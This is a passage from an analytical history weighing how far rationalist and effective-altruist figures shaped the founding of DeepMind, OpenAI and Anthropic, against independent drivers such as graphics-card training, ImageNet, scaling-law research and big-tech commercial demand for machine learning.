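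The founders also knew that rationalists were often critical of OpenAI. Six days after the launch, Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the community, published an essay asking whether AI should be open at all. In January 2016 somebody sent it to Musk with a warning that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world, and Musk forwarded it to the others. Sutskever replied within the hour. He understood the essay's worry that somebody unscrupulous with enough hardware could use openly published research to build an unsafe AI, which would then undergo a "hard takeoff", suddenly becoming far more capable. He agreed that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but defended sharing everything in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment.

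Most of the effort went into recruitment. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Even so, OpenAI paid less than its rivals. Brockman reported in February 2016 that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small share in YC's start-ups. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one team member about $1.25 million a year.

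Altman thought the mission motivated everyone, and the pay gap makes that believable. The mission was to spread the benefits of AI widely instead of leaving them to one company, which is appealing whether or not you have heard of Yudkowsky. Judging by the pay offers, DeepMind and Facebook wanted these researchers, who would otherwise very likely have spent the next few years working on neural networks there. Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that the missing ingredient for AI was powerful new ideas, and that top people mattered more than massive clusters of computers. If he was right, nearly all the same ideas would have emerged without OpenAI, though a large company might not have let the same group concentrate on the same bet.

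Money from effective altruists arrived later. In June 2015 Altman proposed a five-person board to govern the technology, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of effective altruism. That board was never formed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz funds, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. The foundation mainly wanted influence over a lab that already existed, and OpenAI would almost certainly have survived without the grant.

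### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

The most quoted evidence for the rationalists' importance is a tweet Altman posted on 3 February 2023, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky got many in Altman's circle interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable discussion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

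Altman had a reason to needle Yudkowsky, who had become one of the loudest critics of companies like OpenAI. Telling a man who fears AGI that he has done more than anyone to bring it about is an effective insult. In the same post, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) says that Altman could well have been trolling. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. Any influence he had on Altman must therefore have come through his writing or through other people.

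Parts of Altman's taunt are accurate. Mallaby's account supports the claim about DeepMind's funding, which Altman knew only second-hand. Altman directly witnessed the decision to start OpenAI, and founders rarely credit others for such decisions. But in the email first proposing the project, the reasons he gave were that AI was unstoppable and that Google shouldn't be first. Someone who had absorbed a lot of writing about superintelligence could have given those reasons, but so could someone who simply distrusted Google.

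Yudkowsky probably helped make AGI a subject that ambitious people in Silicon Valley talked about, and the founders probably then acted for their own reasons. "More than anyone else" goes well beyond the evidence, and would place him ahead of Hassabis, Sutskever and everyone else who built the systems.

Yudkowsky had spent years trying to persuade people that AGI would be enormously powerful and dangerous, and some of them made more use of the first claim than the second. He said on a podcast in early 2023 that after OpenAI was created, he had cried by himself late at night, thinking that humanity would not rise above itself even at the very end.

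### Anthropic

Of the three labs, Anthropic has the clearest ties to the rationalist community. Its founders left OpenAI over disagreements that included safety, and several had long-standing connections to effective altruism. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. Without these people and their concerns, the company would probably not exist in anything like its present form.

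Anthropic was also the last of the three to be founded. Its founders had already worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so the company can't have caused the breakthrough that made it attractive to investors. Without the effective altruists, the founders might have stayed at OpenAI or used their record there to raise ordinary venture capital, which was much easier in 2021 than when Hassabis pitched investors in 2010.

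### The links compared

The last column of the table separates the evidence that a link existed from the evidence that it changed what happened.

| Link | What it supplied | Likely substitute | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's visit to Webmind, 2000 | Early arguments about AGI and safety at Legg's workplace | Goertzel, Kurzweil and Hutter | Good for the visit, weak for any effect on Legg |
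| Singularity Summit and introduction to Thiel, 2010 | Access to an investor open to AGI | Another guest for the introduction; nothing obvious for the conference | Good for both, though it rests on participants' memories |
| Thiel's investment in DeepMind | $2.25 million when few investors were interested | Small investors in London, or larger ones by about 2012 or 2013 | Good for the investment, weak for the length of any delay |
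| Tallinn's investment in DeepMind | Money in later rounds, for about 1 per cent of the company | Other investors in the same rounds | Strong for the size of the stake, little sign that it was necessary |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | A serious case for worrying about who builds AGI first | Science fiction, Page's remarks and ordinary distrust of Google | Strong that Musk and Altman read it, moderate that it influenced them |
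| Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI's founding | Interest in AGI among people who could fund or build it | Bostrom, Kurzweil and DeepMind's example | Weak to moderate, mainly Altman's half-joking post |
| Brockman's LessWrong reading group | Familiarity with the community's ideas | *Superintelligence* and talk in Silicon Valley | Weak for any effect on his decision |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million, in return for a board seat | Musk and other donors | Strong for the grant, but OpenAI already existed |
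| Effective altruists at Anthropic, from 2021 | Founders, purpose and early money | Staying at OpenAI, or ordinary venture capital | Strong for the link, but it came after GPT-3 |

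## Graphics chips, large datasets and the 2012 breakthrough

In 2010, when DeepMind raised its first money, few researchers in computer vision (the study of getting computers to interpret images) used neural networks. By 2013 the great majority of teams in the field's main contest did. They used an old kind of network. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a forerunner in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun had trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. Since then the field had gained fast, cheap chips and a very large collection of labelled photographs, and there is no sign that anyone in Yudkowsky's circle contributed to either.

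### The trouble with deep networks

Researchers train such networks by backpropagation, which calculates the correction to each weight by starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. At each layer the program multiplies the correction by more numbers, and if these roughly halve it each time, ten layers shrink it to about a thousandth of its size. The layers nearest the input then hardly learn anything. Many researchers had concluded that networks with many layers needed extra steps, such as training each layer separately before training the whole network.

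Cireşan, Meier and colleagues suspected that deep networks might only need more training (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). Hardly anyone had checked, because training a large network on an ordinary processor could take weeks or months. Cireşan's team used a graphics card instead.

### Why graphics cards help

The weights of a layer form a matrix *W*, a table with one row for each unit and one column for each input. To get the layer's sums for a list of input numbers *x*, the program calculates the product *Wx*. In Cireşan's best network, the second layer had 2,000 units with 2,500 inputs each, so *W* held five million weights, and every image took five million multiplications at that layer alone. Training needs two more products of about the same size. One is *W*ᵀ*δ*, which passes the correction *δ* back to the previous layer, and the other is *δx*ᵀ,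 which gives the slope of the loss for each weight. These two products account for four of the six operations per parameter in the formula 6 × *N* × *D*. The rest of the work takes little computation by comparison.

The 2,000 sums don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can compute many at once, as it does with the pixels of a video game. To allow this, its designers use more of the chip for arithmetic and less for the circuits that an ordinary processor uses to store recent data and control which instruction runs next.

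At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng measured the benefit of graphics chips in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). Their Nvidia GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 small cores, trained networks 12 to 72 times faster than a good dual-core processor, with the largest speedups on the largest matrices. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the processor needed more than a day. Earlier networks of the same type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the Stanford team could now train one with about 100 million in roughly a day. Copying data between the computer's main memory and the card could easily take longer than the arithmetic, so they kept all the weights on the card throughout.

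Others had tried this before them. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of Cireşan's co-authors, traces neural networks on graphics cards back to 2004. But until 2007 programmers had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations, which was hard to do and brought only modest gains. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people run general calculations on its cards using a programming language much like the widely used C.

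The idea of training on graphics cards easily passes the independence test. Nvidia wanted more uses for a product it already sold to gamers, and Cireşan and colleagues mention three earlier projects that had put neural networks on graphics cards, none of them at Stanford. The idea was therefore what Merton called a multiple discovery. If Ng's group had done something else in 2009, the delay would probably have been only months.

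### The Swiss networks

Cireşan's team worked at IDSIA, the institute in Lugano where Shane Legg had done his doctorate. Legg took that training in academic AI to DeepMind. The team's money came from a Swiss government innovation fund, for a project on filling in forms, and from a company called Lifeware.

The card made the main part of the training 40 times faster. Training the best network took just under five days, compared with about six months on an ordinary processor. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in a standard test called MNIST, while the best earlier method, which was more complicated, misread 39. That margin is tiny, but the result matters because it came from plain backpropagation, which the team called an "ancient algorithm". In this case at least, faster hardware and many slightly distorted copies of the training images were enough for it to catch up with everything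 researchers had invented since.

A year later *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, did the same for convolutional networks, the kind LeCun had worked on. These networks slide a small grid of weights across the picture to detect the same pattern everywhere, so they need far fewer weights than if each unit had its own. Training took days instead of months, and the networks achieved the best published results on two sets of object pictures and matched the best on MNIST. Replacing a GTX 285 with the newer GTX 480 was enough to make the program two or three times faster. Also in 2011, a group of these networks beat human performance in a traffic sign contest in San Jose, according to Schmidhuber, who has an interest in his own team being credited as first.

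### ImageNet and AlexNet

Images of digits and traffic signs are small and simple. A network would need far more training examples to tell a thousand kinds of object apart in ordinary photographs, and until 2009 nobody had a suitable collection.

Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to build a large dataset of labelled images at Princeton, described in *ImageNet* (2009). They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and hoped to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of its 80,000 groups. They collected photographs from the internet and had them labelled cheaply through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. When Deng presented the database, it held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and it later grew to more than 14 million in over 20,000, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The project depended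 on digital cameras, search engines and cheap online labour, all of which were spreading for reasons unrelated to AGI. It also depended on a few academics willing to spend years on a dataset, which is harder to take for granted.

From 2010 a yearly contest used about 1.2 million of the images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses at what each test photograph showed, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winner's error was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. These programs summarised each picture with hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges, and used learning only to sort the summaries. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in either year.

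In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network, now called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, had 60 million parameters and eight layers of weights. Krizhevsky trained it at the University of Toronto for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards of a model that the Lugano team also owned. The network's error rate was 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. (The often-quoted figure of 15.3 per cent is for a version also trained on extra images.) *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, calls this result the turning point. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks, and in 2015 a Microsoft network reduced the error rate to 3.57 per cent,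 below the roughly 5 per cent of a trained person.

AlexNet was developed independently of the rationalist community. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its creators, had worked on neural networks since before Eliezer Yudkowsky started school. Another creator, Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI in 2015. DeepMind already existed but had no part in the work. OpenAI therefore got one of its most important founders from a research tradition that the rationalists had not influenced.

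It is less clear how soon somebody else would have done it. In 2011 the Lugano team had convolutional networks, fast code and the same cards, and had just won a vision contest, which suggests that the Toronto team was only a year or two ahead. But only one entry in the 2012 contest used a deep network, even though millions of people owned suitable cards by then and the photographs had been available since 2009. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later said that most of the field had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before that result. Even when the hardware is affordable and the data is public, most of the people who could combine them may be working on something else.

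### From a thousand machines to three

In 2012 researchers at Google published an experiment in which a network with over a billion parameters learned to detect faces and cats from unlabelled YouTube images. The experiment ran on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. Andrew Ng, who had worked on it, then tried to do the same at Stanford with much less hardware.

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on ten million YouTube thumbnails, using three servers with four gaming cards each. Three of the four operations their program used most were the matrix products described above. The training images had no face labels, but one of the network's units could separate faces from other pictures with 88.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.7 per cent for guessing.

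The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and Stanford's at about $20,000. The lower figure presumably refers to the three servers, since the 64 cards in another version the team built would alone have cost more. If both figures are roughly right, the cost of equipment for such work fell fifty-fold in about a year.

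Most of that fall came from replacing ordinary processors with graphics cards, a saving that a lab can make only once. It was also difficult to achieve. The cards had to exchange data constantly, so the team needed special networking equipment, and their first attempt at the main calculation ran at less than a third of the cards' full speed. They had help from an Nvidia researcher and from one of the people behind Google's experiment. Strictly, this makes it a follower case, though the team was following Google. Still, it shows that by 2013 a university group could afford experiments that had needed a large company's data centre the year before.

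### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 important AI systems going back to 1952. Until 2010, training computation doubled about every 21 months. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so AI researchers were mostly getting more computation by buying newer machines. From 2010 to 2022, training computation doubled every 5.7 months, with a plausible range of four to nine months.

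The faster growth can't all have come from falling prices. The computation in a training run is the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so the rates of doubling add up:

1/*T*(total) = 1/*T*(price) + 1/*T*(spending),

where each *T* is a doubling time. Moore's law suggests about 24 months for *T*(price). Cireşan and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that computing power per euro had grown between 100 and 1,000 times a decade, which works out at 12 to 18 months. With *T*(total) at 5.7 months, spending must have doubled every 7.5 to 11 months, and cheaper chips explain between a quarter and a half of the growth. "Spending" here covers everything other than price, including longer training runs and the switch to graphics cards. A 40-fold gain from that switch is worth about five doublings, or two and a half years of growth at the new pace.

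The price would largely have kept falling without any AGI lab, because gamers' spending funded better chips. This is less true of recent years, when Nvidia has designed its most expensive chips for AI and Google has made its own AI chips, so spending on AI now funds some of the progress in hardware.

The labs with rationalist ties had more influence on spending. Sevilla and colleagues see a separate group of very large models appearing in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. These models needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the trend predicted. Sevilla and colleagues also cite a count by Alex Lyzhov in which DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the most computation of any model in 2017 and OpenAI's GPT-3 used the most in 2020, only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

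But leading a trend is different from causing it. The authors chose which models belonged to the large group partly by judgement, and when they looked only at record-setting models, growth was as fast before September 2015 as after. Smaller models also went on doubling every six months or so throughout, which suggests that a great many organisations were raising their budgets. And DeepMind was spending Google's money by then. (Open Philanthropy funded Sevilla, so the wider network helped pay for some of the best evidence on its own influence.)

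Even so, cheaper chips alone would not have produced GPT-3 by 2020. AlexNet trained on two cards, each doing about a trillion operations a second, so its training took at most 10¹⁸ operations. GPT-3 needed about 300,000 times as many. If the price of computation halves every one to two years, someone spending no more than Krizhevsky did would have had to wait until at least 2030 to train GPT-3. Even a company willing to pay half as much as another for a training run has to wait one to two years longer, and one willing to pay a tenth as much has to wait roughly three to seven years longer. Better methods would shorten these waits by reducing the computation needed.

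When frontier AI arrived therefore depended heavily on how much people were willing to pay for a larger network, and in 2013 they had little reason to pay more. Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11 billion parameters, six times the size of their first, on the same images and expected it to do better. Its best units were slightly worse at recognising faces and a few points worse at recognising cats.

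## Evidence that larger models would keep improving

Groups that increased both the size of their models and the amount of training data mostly found that results kept improving. Microsoft researchers had evidence of this in 2001, and by the end of 2017 a team at Baidu had measured how fast results improved. OpenAI's better-known study appeared two years after Baidu's. Coates and colleagues got discouraging results from the 11-billion-parameter network they trained in 2013, but they had made it six times bigger without giving it any more images.

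### More text and more photographs

In 2001 researchers usually trained language programs on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions of words were already online. At Microsoft, Banko and Brill (2001) used up to a billion words in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They trained programs to choose between words that writers often mix up, such as "then" and "than". The word in the original text served as the right answer, so nobody needed to label the examples by hand. Large language models get their training answers in the same way. The programs kept improving as the amount of text grew, which suggested that collecting more text might improve results more than refining programs trained on very little.

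Google took this approach to translation. Translation programs of that period generated several versions of a sentence and used a language model to score how natural each one sounded. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes such models built from up to two trillion words, more than six times as much text as OpenAI later used for GPT-3. The largest was a table of how often each of 300 billion short word sequences occurred. When a sequence was missing, the program looked up a shorter one and applied a fixed penalty. With enough text, this crude method, called Stupid Backoff, came close to the quality of a much more careful one. But counts for "a black cat" don't help with "a grey cat", so there was a limit to how far extra text could improve this kind of model. Still, eight years before OpenAI existed, Google had a commercial reason to train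 language models on trillions of words.

Computer vision was slower to use more data. In the five years after AlexNet, chips became much faster and networks much larger, but researchers kept training on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used 300 million photographs that Google had already collected. Software had labelled them, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Even so, a network trained on both these photographs and ImageNet scored 37.4 out of 100 on a test of finding objects in pictures, compared with 34.3 for one trained only on ImageNet. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a 2018 study of Instagram photographs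 found the same pattern.

Larger networks gained more from the extra photographs, about 3 points for one with 152 layers and 1.9 for one with 50. An earlier study had found that scores levelled off at 100 million images, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to its smaller networks. Most of the researchers they had asked expected a much larger dataset to bring some gain, with diminishing returns, yet the field had spent almost no time collecting one. Training took two months on 50 graphics cards, and the team stopped it well before its planned end, so the results probably understate the benefit of the extra data.

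### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues looked for a general rule in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took leading networks for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition, and divided each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. For each portion, they searched for the best network size, then measured that network's error on unseen examples. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

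In all four fields the error followed a power law,

error = *a* · *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the amount of training data. (Later studies used the same formula with the number of parameters or the amount of computation as *N*.) The constant *a* depends on the task and the network's design, and *b* determines how quickly the error falls. Multiplying *N* by ten always multiplies the error by 10^(−*b*), whatever *N* was to begin with. On a graph with logarithmic scales the formula gives a straight line, so researchers can test a few small networks and extend the line to estimate how a large one would do.

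The line can't continue forever, since nobody can predict the next word perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds a constant to the formula to represent the error that remains at any scale, and treats the law as a description of the measured range.

The exponents differed greatly between tasks. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents that the Baidu team reported.

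| Task | Exponent *b* | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | About 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | About 1,600 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 26% | About 220 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 50% | About 10 times |
| Classifying photographs | 0.309 | 51% | About 9 times |

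The comparison is loose, because the first two rows measure loss and the others count wrong answers. But a Baidu manager who read these results in 2017 would have had little reason to pick text prediction over other areas for more spending. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to become much more accurate.

They also found that a better network design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. The team recommended scale as the lower-risk way to improve accuracy, because people could calculate the gain from more data and larger networks in advance, whereas new designs depend on somebody having a good idea. OpenAI later became famous for a similar view, and this team worked at a search company with no known rationalist ties.

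### From Baidu's law to OpenAI's

The Baidu team had to search for the best network at every size, including the largest and most expensive. In September 2019 Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, offered a cheaper way. The team, based mainly at universities including MIT, combined parameters and data in one formula. Leaving aside a correction for very small networks, it is

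error = *A* · *N*^(−*α*) + *B* · *D*^(−*β*) + *E*,

where *N* is now the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data and *E* is the error that remains at any scale. If only *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the other two stay put. That may be why Coates's larger network was no better than his smaller one. From networks with up to a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data, the formula predicted the error at full size to within about 5 per cent. But the largest language model in these tests had only 41 million parameters.

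Four months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported OpenAI's measurements, mainly of transformers that predict text, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion word fragments of training data. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation, each measured when nothing else limited the model's performance. The network's proportions hardly mattered, so a short, wide transformer did almost as well as a tall, narrow one with the same number of parameters.

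With *b* = 0.076, a model ten times larger has a loss 16 per cent lower, since 10^(−0.076) = 0.84. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right fragment a probability of about 1 in 20. A model ten times larger would have a loss of 2.52 and typically give it about 1 in 12. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

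OpenAI's most original contribution was a rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size, *N*, grows as the 0.73 power of the computation. By this rule, a lab with ten times the computation should make its model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. They also advised stopping training well before the loss stopped falling, because a larger model would reach the same loss with less computation.

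This rule's numbers were wrong. *How much data do you need?* (2024) reports that DeepMind repeated the exercise in 2022 and concluded that each doubling of the model needs a doubling of the training text. The LessWrong post *is the scaling race finally on* attributes the change mostly to better training settings. Given a hundred times the computation, a lab would build a model about 29 times larger under OpenAI's rule and 10 times larger under DeepMind's. So OpenAI's rule gave labs a stronger reason to build giant models than the evidence supported.

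The power law was nearly obvious from the earlier work. Baidu had found one for text with two different kinds of network, so it would have been surprising if transformers hadn't followed one too. Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's papers as perhaps the closest to their own, and acknowledged that the Rosenfeld team had made similar predictions about model and dataset size. The Rosenfeld and Kaplan teams published a few months apart, a multiple discovery in Merton's sense. The rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data was less obvious. Baidu had asked which network was best for a given amount of data, and its answers implied that data should grow faster than the network. OpenAI concluded that the network should grow faster, and DeepMind's later answer falls between the two.

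OpenAI's exponent for data, 0.095, was also higher than Baidu's figure for words. At OpenAI's rate, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data, compared with 36,000 times at Baidu's. The two teams used different texts and units, so the transformer may not explain the difference, but OpenAI's numbers made scaling language models look more worthwhile.

People in the wider rationalist network played a large part in the OpenAI paper. Four of its ten authors later helped found Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who had worked at Baidu before joining OpenAI. The authors also thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, both well known for their work on AI risk, for their comments. But most of the paper's central idea was already public, and without the paper, researchers would probably have had something similar within a year.

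### Knowing the law and acting on it

The most serious objection to this estimate is that Baidu knew the scaling law for two years and never built a giant language model. Baidu didn't hide the result, either. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2018) listed Joel Hestness as a speaker at its AI conference in San Francisco that September, and his speaker biography mentioned his work on scaling.

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Baidu researchers Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the 2017 measurements to work out what such a model would need. They designed a word-prediction model with 23.8 billion parameters, to be trained on 77 billion words, about 23 times the parameters and 100 times the data of the best models they knew. They noted that Google researchers had already written about wanting a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion words. But their main recommendation was for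 chip designers to add more memory.

On this view, Baidu lacked a reason to want a much better predictor of text. Its 2017 paper describes language models as useful parts of systems for speech recognition and translation, and a somewhat better model has limited value for those purposes. Someone who thinks, as Shane Legg did, that an extremely good predictor is most of the way to a general agent would see the same graph as a route to AGI. If few people outside the rationalists' circle took that idea seriously, the circle may have supplied the motive for building larger models, even though it didn't discover the scaling law.

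One reply is that Baidu had the wrong kind of network. The transformer was only six months old when the 2017 paper came out, and the Baidu team had tested recurrent networks, an older kind that reads one word at a time. Their largest experiments ran out of memory, and the longest took six weeks. By the 2019 estimate, a single pass through the 77 billion words would take one chip about 84 years and need 272 gigabytes of memory, when a good chip had 32. With 2,048 chips and a slimmed-down design, it would take about a week, but the chips would be idle most of the time. The training would lower the loss by about a quarter. Baidu's decision in 2017 is therefore weak evidence about what companies would have done a few years later, once they were used to transformers.

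Money was not the main obstacle. Running 2,048 chips for a week takes about 40 years of chip time, less than Baidu had already used to measure the law, though Baidu's chips were older. Renting a comparable chip then typically cost about $3 an hour, so a single pass would have cost roughly $1 million. Any large technology company could have paid that, whatever it believed about AGI.

The reply is stronger for 2017 than for 2019. By 2019 the transformer was about two years old, yet Hestness and colleagues still based their design for a word model on a recurrent network. If the cost was so low, something other than cost must have kept Baidu from trying.

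Part of the explanation is that the scaling law predicts loss, and nobody knew how useful a model with a lower loss would be. Kaplan and colleagues listed this as an open question, noting that a smooth fall in loss could hide large changes in what a model can do. No one could tell from the graph that a somewhat lower loss would let a model write usable computer code or answer questions it had never seen. A company with ordinary commercial aims could reasonably decide that a slightly better translation system wasn't worth the trouble, while people who already expected AGI had a reason to build the model and find out. But at these prices, one curious team at one large company could have run the same test, so it is hard to believe that it would have been delayed by many years.

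## Commercial demand for machine learning

The largest internet companies were making money from machine learning long before chatbots were sold. According to The Conversation, firms such as Microsoft had widely adopted ideas from the field before 2012, when few outsiders paid attention to it. Much of their business depended on predicting what people would click, say or want to read, so better predictions earned them more money regardless of what their developers thought about AGI.

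Advertising is the simplest example. It brought in about nine-tenths of Google's revenue in 2015, and many advertisers paid only when somebody clicked. The expected income from showing an advertisement once is the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose advertisement A pays $2 a click and has a 1 per cent chance of being clicked, while B pays $1 and has a 3 per cent chance. Showing A is worth 2 cents and showing B is worth 3. A program that wrongly estimates A's chance at 2 per cent will value it at 4 cents and show it instead of B, losing the company a cent on average. A billion such mistakes cost $10 million. Ranking search results and recommending videos also involve predicting what a person will choose.

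Phones created a demand for speech recognition, because typing on a small screen is slow. Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview that two of his students showed in 2009 that a neural network could do the first stage, interpreting the sounds, slightly better than methods that others had refined over a long period (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). By 2012 Google had built this into Android phones, which in Hinton's view caught up with Apple's Siri. Photo tagging had a similar appeal, since a program that recognises dogs lets people search for pictures of them that nobody has labelled.

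Google Brain began at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. 9to5Google reported that Astro Teller, the head of Google X, claimed Brain was producing value for Google comparable to the total costs of Google X. Teller had an interest in making his laboratory look worthwhile, and "value" is vaguer than revenue, but he could hardly have made the claim unless Google's products were using Brain's work.

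### Google's new translator

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a neural network built to replace Google's older translator, which assembled sentences from short phrases. Eight layers processed the original sentence and another eight produced the translation. Simply stacking layers had worked well up to about four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so the team added each layer's input to its output, which helped corrections made during training reach the early layers.

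People who compared Google Translate's old and new systems found 60 per cent fewer errors on average in the new one's translations between English and French, Spanish or Chinese. The test used simple, isolated sentences, so the gain on a contract or a novel may have been smaller. The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) gives an example of the old system's output, a translated Hemingway passage about a leopard that ended with the words "there is no that nobody explained". It also describes how Google Translate became the top trend on Japanese Twitter within hours of one researcher's post about the improvement.

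### The auction for Geoffrey Hinton's company

Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever incorporated DNNresearch in 2012, the year their network won the ImageNet contest. The company had no product and consisted only of the three of them. According to 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Baidu offered $12 million, and then Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid in an auction that December.

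Google won at $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) also gives the $44 million price. Hinton stopped the bidding because he wanted to work at Google, so Baidu may have been willing to pay more.

Of the four bidders, only DeepMind had rationalist ties, and it was a small start-up that couldn't compete with the others for long. Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all large companies with no known rationalist influence, were bidding for the same researchers only two months after the contest result and three years before OpenAI existed. This is about the strongest evidence available that commercial demand arose independently of the rationalists.

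By early 2013, Google was also recruiting people with the promise of enough computing power to run very large models. Its research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to "run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". Giving a famous researcher a lot of computers is still a smaller commitment than making large models the purpose of a company, as OpenAI later did.

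The competition soon spread beyond Hinton. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016), citing the data firm Quid, reported that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion in 2015 on deals to expand in AI, four times as much as in 2010. OpenAI launched only in December 2015, so it can't have caused much of that increase.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google agreed to buy DeepMind in January 2014. The start-up had at least 50 staff and had raised more than $50 million, according to a report quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. Its website described algorithms for games, e-commerce and simulations, so even a company founded to build AGI presented itself as a maker of useful software.

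Google didn't disclose what it paid for DeepMind, and published figures differ. At the time, Re/code reported $400 million and The Information reported more than $500 million. A 2026 tianpan.co review of Mallaby's biography gives $650 million. The Conversation gives £400 million, which was about $660 million at the exchange rate then, so Re/code's figure may have been in pounds rather than dollars.

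ETCentric also reports that Facebook had been in serious talks to buy DeepMind late in 2013. Two large firms without rationalist founders therefore wanted the company, though their reasons are less clear. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes Re/code's report that Google was largely buying talent. The price is consistent with that, since $650 million for 50 people is $13 million each, slightly less than Google had paid per person for DNNresearch.

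But according to the same report, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led the deal himself. If Musk's account of their argument is right, Page had strong opinions about machines that might outlast humanity, and he may have liked DeepMind's ambition as well as its staff. The purchase is therefore weaker evidence of commercial demand than the auction is.

Without Thiel's early money, there might have been no DeepMind for sale in 2014. Google and Facebook would still have been trying to hire many of the same researchers, but they would have been less likely to get them as one group with a single goal. According to The Information, Google also agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The board reflected the founders' concerns, and ordinary hiring would probably not have led to one.

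### Microsoft's fear of Google

In 2019, a rival's progress with language models alarmed Microsoft. On 12 June its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. Quartz reported that a heavily redacted copy of the email became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

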